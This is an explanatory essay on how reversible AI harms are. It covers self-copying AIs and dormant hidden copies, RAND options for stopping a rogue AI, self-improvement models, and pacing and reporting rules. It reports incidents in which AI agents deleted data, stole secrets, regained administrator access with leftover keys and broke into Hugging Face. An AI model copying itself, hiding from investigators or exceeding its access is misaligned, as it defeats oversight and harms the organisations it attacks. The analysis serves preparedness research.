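People can reverse an action even when it is too late to stop it. At PocketOS, for example, an agent deleted data that Railway later recovered.

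| Harm | What people can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data with a separate backup | Nearly all the data, in minutes to days | Recent work and the time without service |
| Stolen secrets | Security, by replacing passwords and keys | The privacy of anything the thief has read |
| Copies of an AI running elsewhere | Control over the copies that people find | Control over any copy they miss |
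| Damaged infrastructure | Service, after hours to years of repairs | Whatever depended on it in the meantime |
| Deaths | Nothing | The people who died |

How long a repair takes can matter as much as whether it is possible. A hospital can run on its generators through an hour's power cut, but a cut of several weeks could kill patients, even if engineers eventually restore the whole grid.

Copies of an AI are hard to eliminate because people have to find every one, and any copy they miss could make more. Suppose an AI has copied itself to 1,000 servers, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy. They would miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000.

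A large model is hard to hide while it runs because it uses a lot of power and expensive chips that somebody is paying for. A dormant copy is easier to hide because it is only a file. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once people relax their precautions. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July, when agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

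### Why physical harm takes time

Killing large numbers of people or wrecking a country's industry usually takes many physical steps. Someone has to obtain materials, make something, test it, transport it and put it in place. Faster planning doesn't make cells grow or ships sail any faster.

Suppose a plan has ten physical steps that take a week each, with a day of planning before each one, for a total of 80 days. By Amdahl's law, an AI that plans a million times faster still needs 70 days. Physical steps also involve suppliers, couriers and neighbours who might notice something.

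Even the route to molecular machinery that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 took about a week, which left very little room for a failed experiment.

However, an AI might not need to build anything, because people have already connected power stations, water pumps, vehicles and factories to computer networks. In December 2015, human attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three electricity companies. They had been inside the networks for at least six months, but they attacked the three companies within about half an hour of one another.

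An AI could probably shorten that kind of preparation a great deal. But crews in Ukraine restored power within about six hours by closing the circuit breakers by hand at the substations. They could do this because the attack had switched equipment off without destroying it. Destroying large transformers would have been much harder to reverse, since manufacturers build them to order and customers have recently waited two years or more.

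An AI could also get people to do the physical work by hiring, deceiving or threatening them. This is plausible because someone who takes a job online may never meet the employer. But relying on people would bring back some of the delay, because they work at human speed and any of them might ask questions or call the police.

Physical delays are therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could cause a global catastrophe within minutes of escaping. They are a weaker reason to expect people to stop it, because an AI that stays hidden can wait out the delays.

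### What people could do after an AI had spread

In July, OpenAI was able to end its agents' campaign by stopping its own test runs, though finding them all took more than a week. An AI running on computers around the world would be much harder to stop. The American research organisation RAND published several studies of this problem in 2025.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three things that the United States might do alone and at short notice:

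1. Detonate nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but a single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack.
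2. Shut down the internet. The most practical target is the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other machines keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.
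3. Release other AI programs to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to delete it. Nobody has built such programs, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet wouldn't remove the AI, and people would have to hunt for it without using the internet. If they knew which machines it was on, they could cut the power to a single data centre or region, with far less damage. So the damage done by stopping an AI depends heavily on how far it has spread by the time anyone notices.

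Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times to test how officials might decide. Participants played senior members of the US government during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They had wanted quite different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. RAND wrote the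 week's delay and the extent of the spread into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that a real attack would go this way. But it suggests that not knowing who is responsible could delay a decision even when everyone can see the damage.

Gruetzemacher divides such emergencies into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". In the worst cases where control can be regained, governments might have to shut down power and industry, which could kill people who depend on life support. But Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can turn some "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. For example, power plants could have manual shutdown controls, and autonomous machines could have hardware locks that let them work only with human authorisation. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown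 in time if they expect the public to get through it.

### A lead that grows

If an AI stays ten hours ahead of the people supervising it, they can still investigate what it did and repair the damage, but if its lead doubles every month, they fall further behind while they investigate. The usual explanation for how a lead could grow this way is a self-improvement loop. AI systems find better algorithms for training and running AI, those algorithms produce a more capable AI, and that AI finds the next improvements sooner. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time and the Darwin Gödel Machine's better tools are modest examples of the first step.

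Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. The nonprofit's model holds the amount of computer hardware fixed, so all progress has to come from software. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around an AI model.

A simple version starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas go first, so the next doubling takes more papers:

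- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down.
- If each takes 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and the simple model reaches infinity after eight months.

The tipping point is a doubling in the number of papers, because the number of researchers also doubles. Forethought expresses this with one quantity:

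*r* = the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of total research effort

Total effort includes all the research done so far. One doubling of software therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Twice as many researchers do the work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the model gives:

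| *r* | Length of successive doublings, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120 | 8 times the capability after 7 months |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 32 times after about 10 months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 and so on | About 4,000 times after a year |
| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11 and so on | No limit in the model, which reaches infinity after about 102 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 and so on | The same after about 81 days |

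Forethought expects physical limits to end the acceleration at some point, but it doesn't know how far beyond human ability those limits are.

To estimate *r*, Forethought used research by Epoch AI that compares past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT. These figures mostly measure efficiency and don't count entirely new abilities. After adjusting for such omissions, Forethought's best guess was that *r* is between 1 and 4.

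### Whether computing power would hold it back

Those estimates come from years when researchers' computing power kept growing. They needed it to run experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to more and better chips. If computing power stayed fixed, a million AI researchers could be unable to test most of their ideas.

Because of this, Forethought lowers its best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2, but it also gives reasons why *r* might stay high. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can often predict how a large model will perform from much smaller ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as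 soon as the result is clear.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, still called limited computing power "the strongest objection" in an interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that automating the research effort alone wouldn't produce enormous progress.

Training time is another obstacle. If every new model takes two months to train, there can be at most six generations in a year, however quickly the AI researchers think. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. Training time would then delay the acceleration more than prevent it, as long as efficiency kept improving.

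The range of 0.5 to 2 includes the tipping point, so the model doesn't show whether progress would speed up. Its more useful result may be that even the slow cases are fast by government standards. With *r* at 0.7, AI would become about 30 times as capable in less than a year before progress slowed. The model also assumes fixed hardware, which is cautious because companies are still buying chips.

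A fast loop isn't a catastrophe in itself. It would begin in data centres that people can switch off, and they could keep the older models. It becomes hard to reverse if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, if hospitals and power grids can't run without it, or if researchers can no longer tell whether its work is sound. They could lose that ability without any visible incident.

### Seven times faster

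Some recent data look like the start of such an acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, progress that used to take a year takes about seven weeks.

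A commenter called gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model that combined two years of research, mostly by people, and larger training runs followed. The timing fits, but two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044. The new rate does that in about three and a half months, so a backlog alone doesn't seem to explain the faster fall. However, the old rate may understate the backlog, because it comes from the period when OpenAI was struggling. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, but nine months of data are not enough to show whether it will.

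Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to models that reason before answering. That was an important new method, but one new method can speed up progress without any self-improvement loop.

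There is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up the people who build it. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues this implies Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive. A self-sustaining loop would require productivity gains to keep growing faster than the remaining problems get harder, which a single figure can't show.

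### Reporting deadlines and waiting periods

California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for such models allows five days for a serious security breach, including an AI copying itself to outside systems, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

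All of these clocks start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect one, so they do nothing about the time before that. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, nine days after they first stole secrets from the company's live systems. A 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on August 4, 24 days after the theft. (OpenAI disclosed its part much sooner.)

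Reporting a problem also doesn't stop it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 at least names AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

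Developers can also slow the loop itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

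The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will hardly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, and thinks that is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime. Six weeks of work on security could be valuable even if the next model is just as capable, so the estimate isn't a fair test of the delay's main purpose.

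Waiting before using a new model has a larger effect, because it delays the step where each model helps build the next. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if developers did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

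These are outputs of a model with wide uncertainty, and how much the extra time matters depends on how fast the loop runs. In Forethought's model, if the first doubling takes 30 days, capability doubles twice in 90 days when *r* is 0.5 and six times when *r* is 2. A regulator who took 90 days to act would then face an AI either four or 64 times as capable as the one that first caused concern.

Companies could instead agree on limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they not go below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could do more of that training and stay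 within the limit. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, which can shrink a six-week delay to a few days.

### One chance, slow institutions or limited chips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an argument that doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. Developers can't choose exactly what aims an AI system gets from its training. If an AI became far more capable than people and had different aims, it would get its way, just as a far stronger chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Developers can safely make mistakes with weaker systems, but they can't fully test how an AI behaves when it is able to take over until it has that ability, and a mistake at that point could be fatal.

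Physical delays only partly answer this. A patient AI could be useful for years while people built the factories and robots it would need to operate without humans. The argument is weaker if capabilities grow gradually, because people would learn from many smaller failures, such as the July intrusion, before facing an AI that could win. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons would carry over to a much more capable system. Nobody can check this in advance, so their position is hard to confirm or refute.

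Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming it ends in superintelligence. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Even a brilliant new method has little effect until companies, hospitals and governments reorganise their work around it.

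*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A self-improvement loop depends on real research projects, so it may run more slowly than we would expect from test scores.

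Slow adoption protects much less against an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having to reorganise anything. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore works better against a sudden transformation of society than against a campaign on computer networks. Their main recommendation, making society more resilient, applies to both. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and resilience in the form of backups, spare equipment and manual controls makes harm reversible.

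Others disagree mainly about timing. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields because it has unusually clear answers and needs no laboratory. AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science, since much of it is code that a computer can score, but the large experiments are slow and expensive.

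Erdil expects a longer wait. In the 2025 Transformer interview, he said AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering by itself, which is no longer true. His other arguments have held up better, including that chips are scarce and that AI systems have to observe the real world because they can't work out all its details by reasoning. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years after the debate was published. The EU's postponed rules for AI in regulated products won't apply until August 2028, late in that period.
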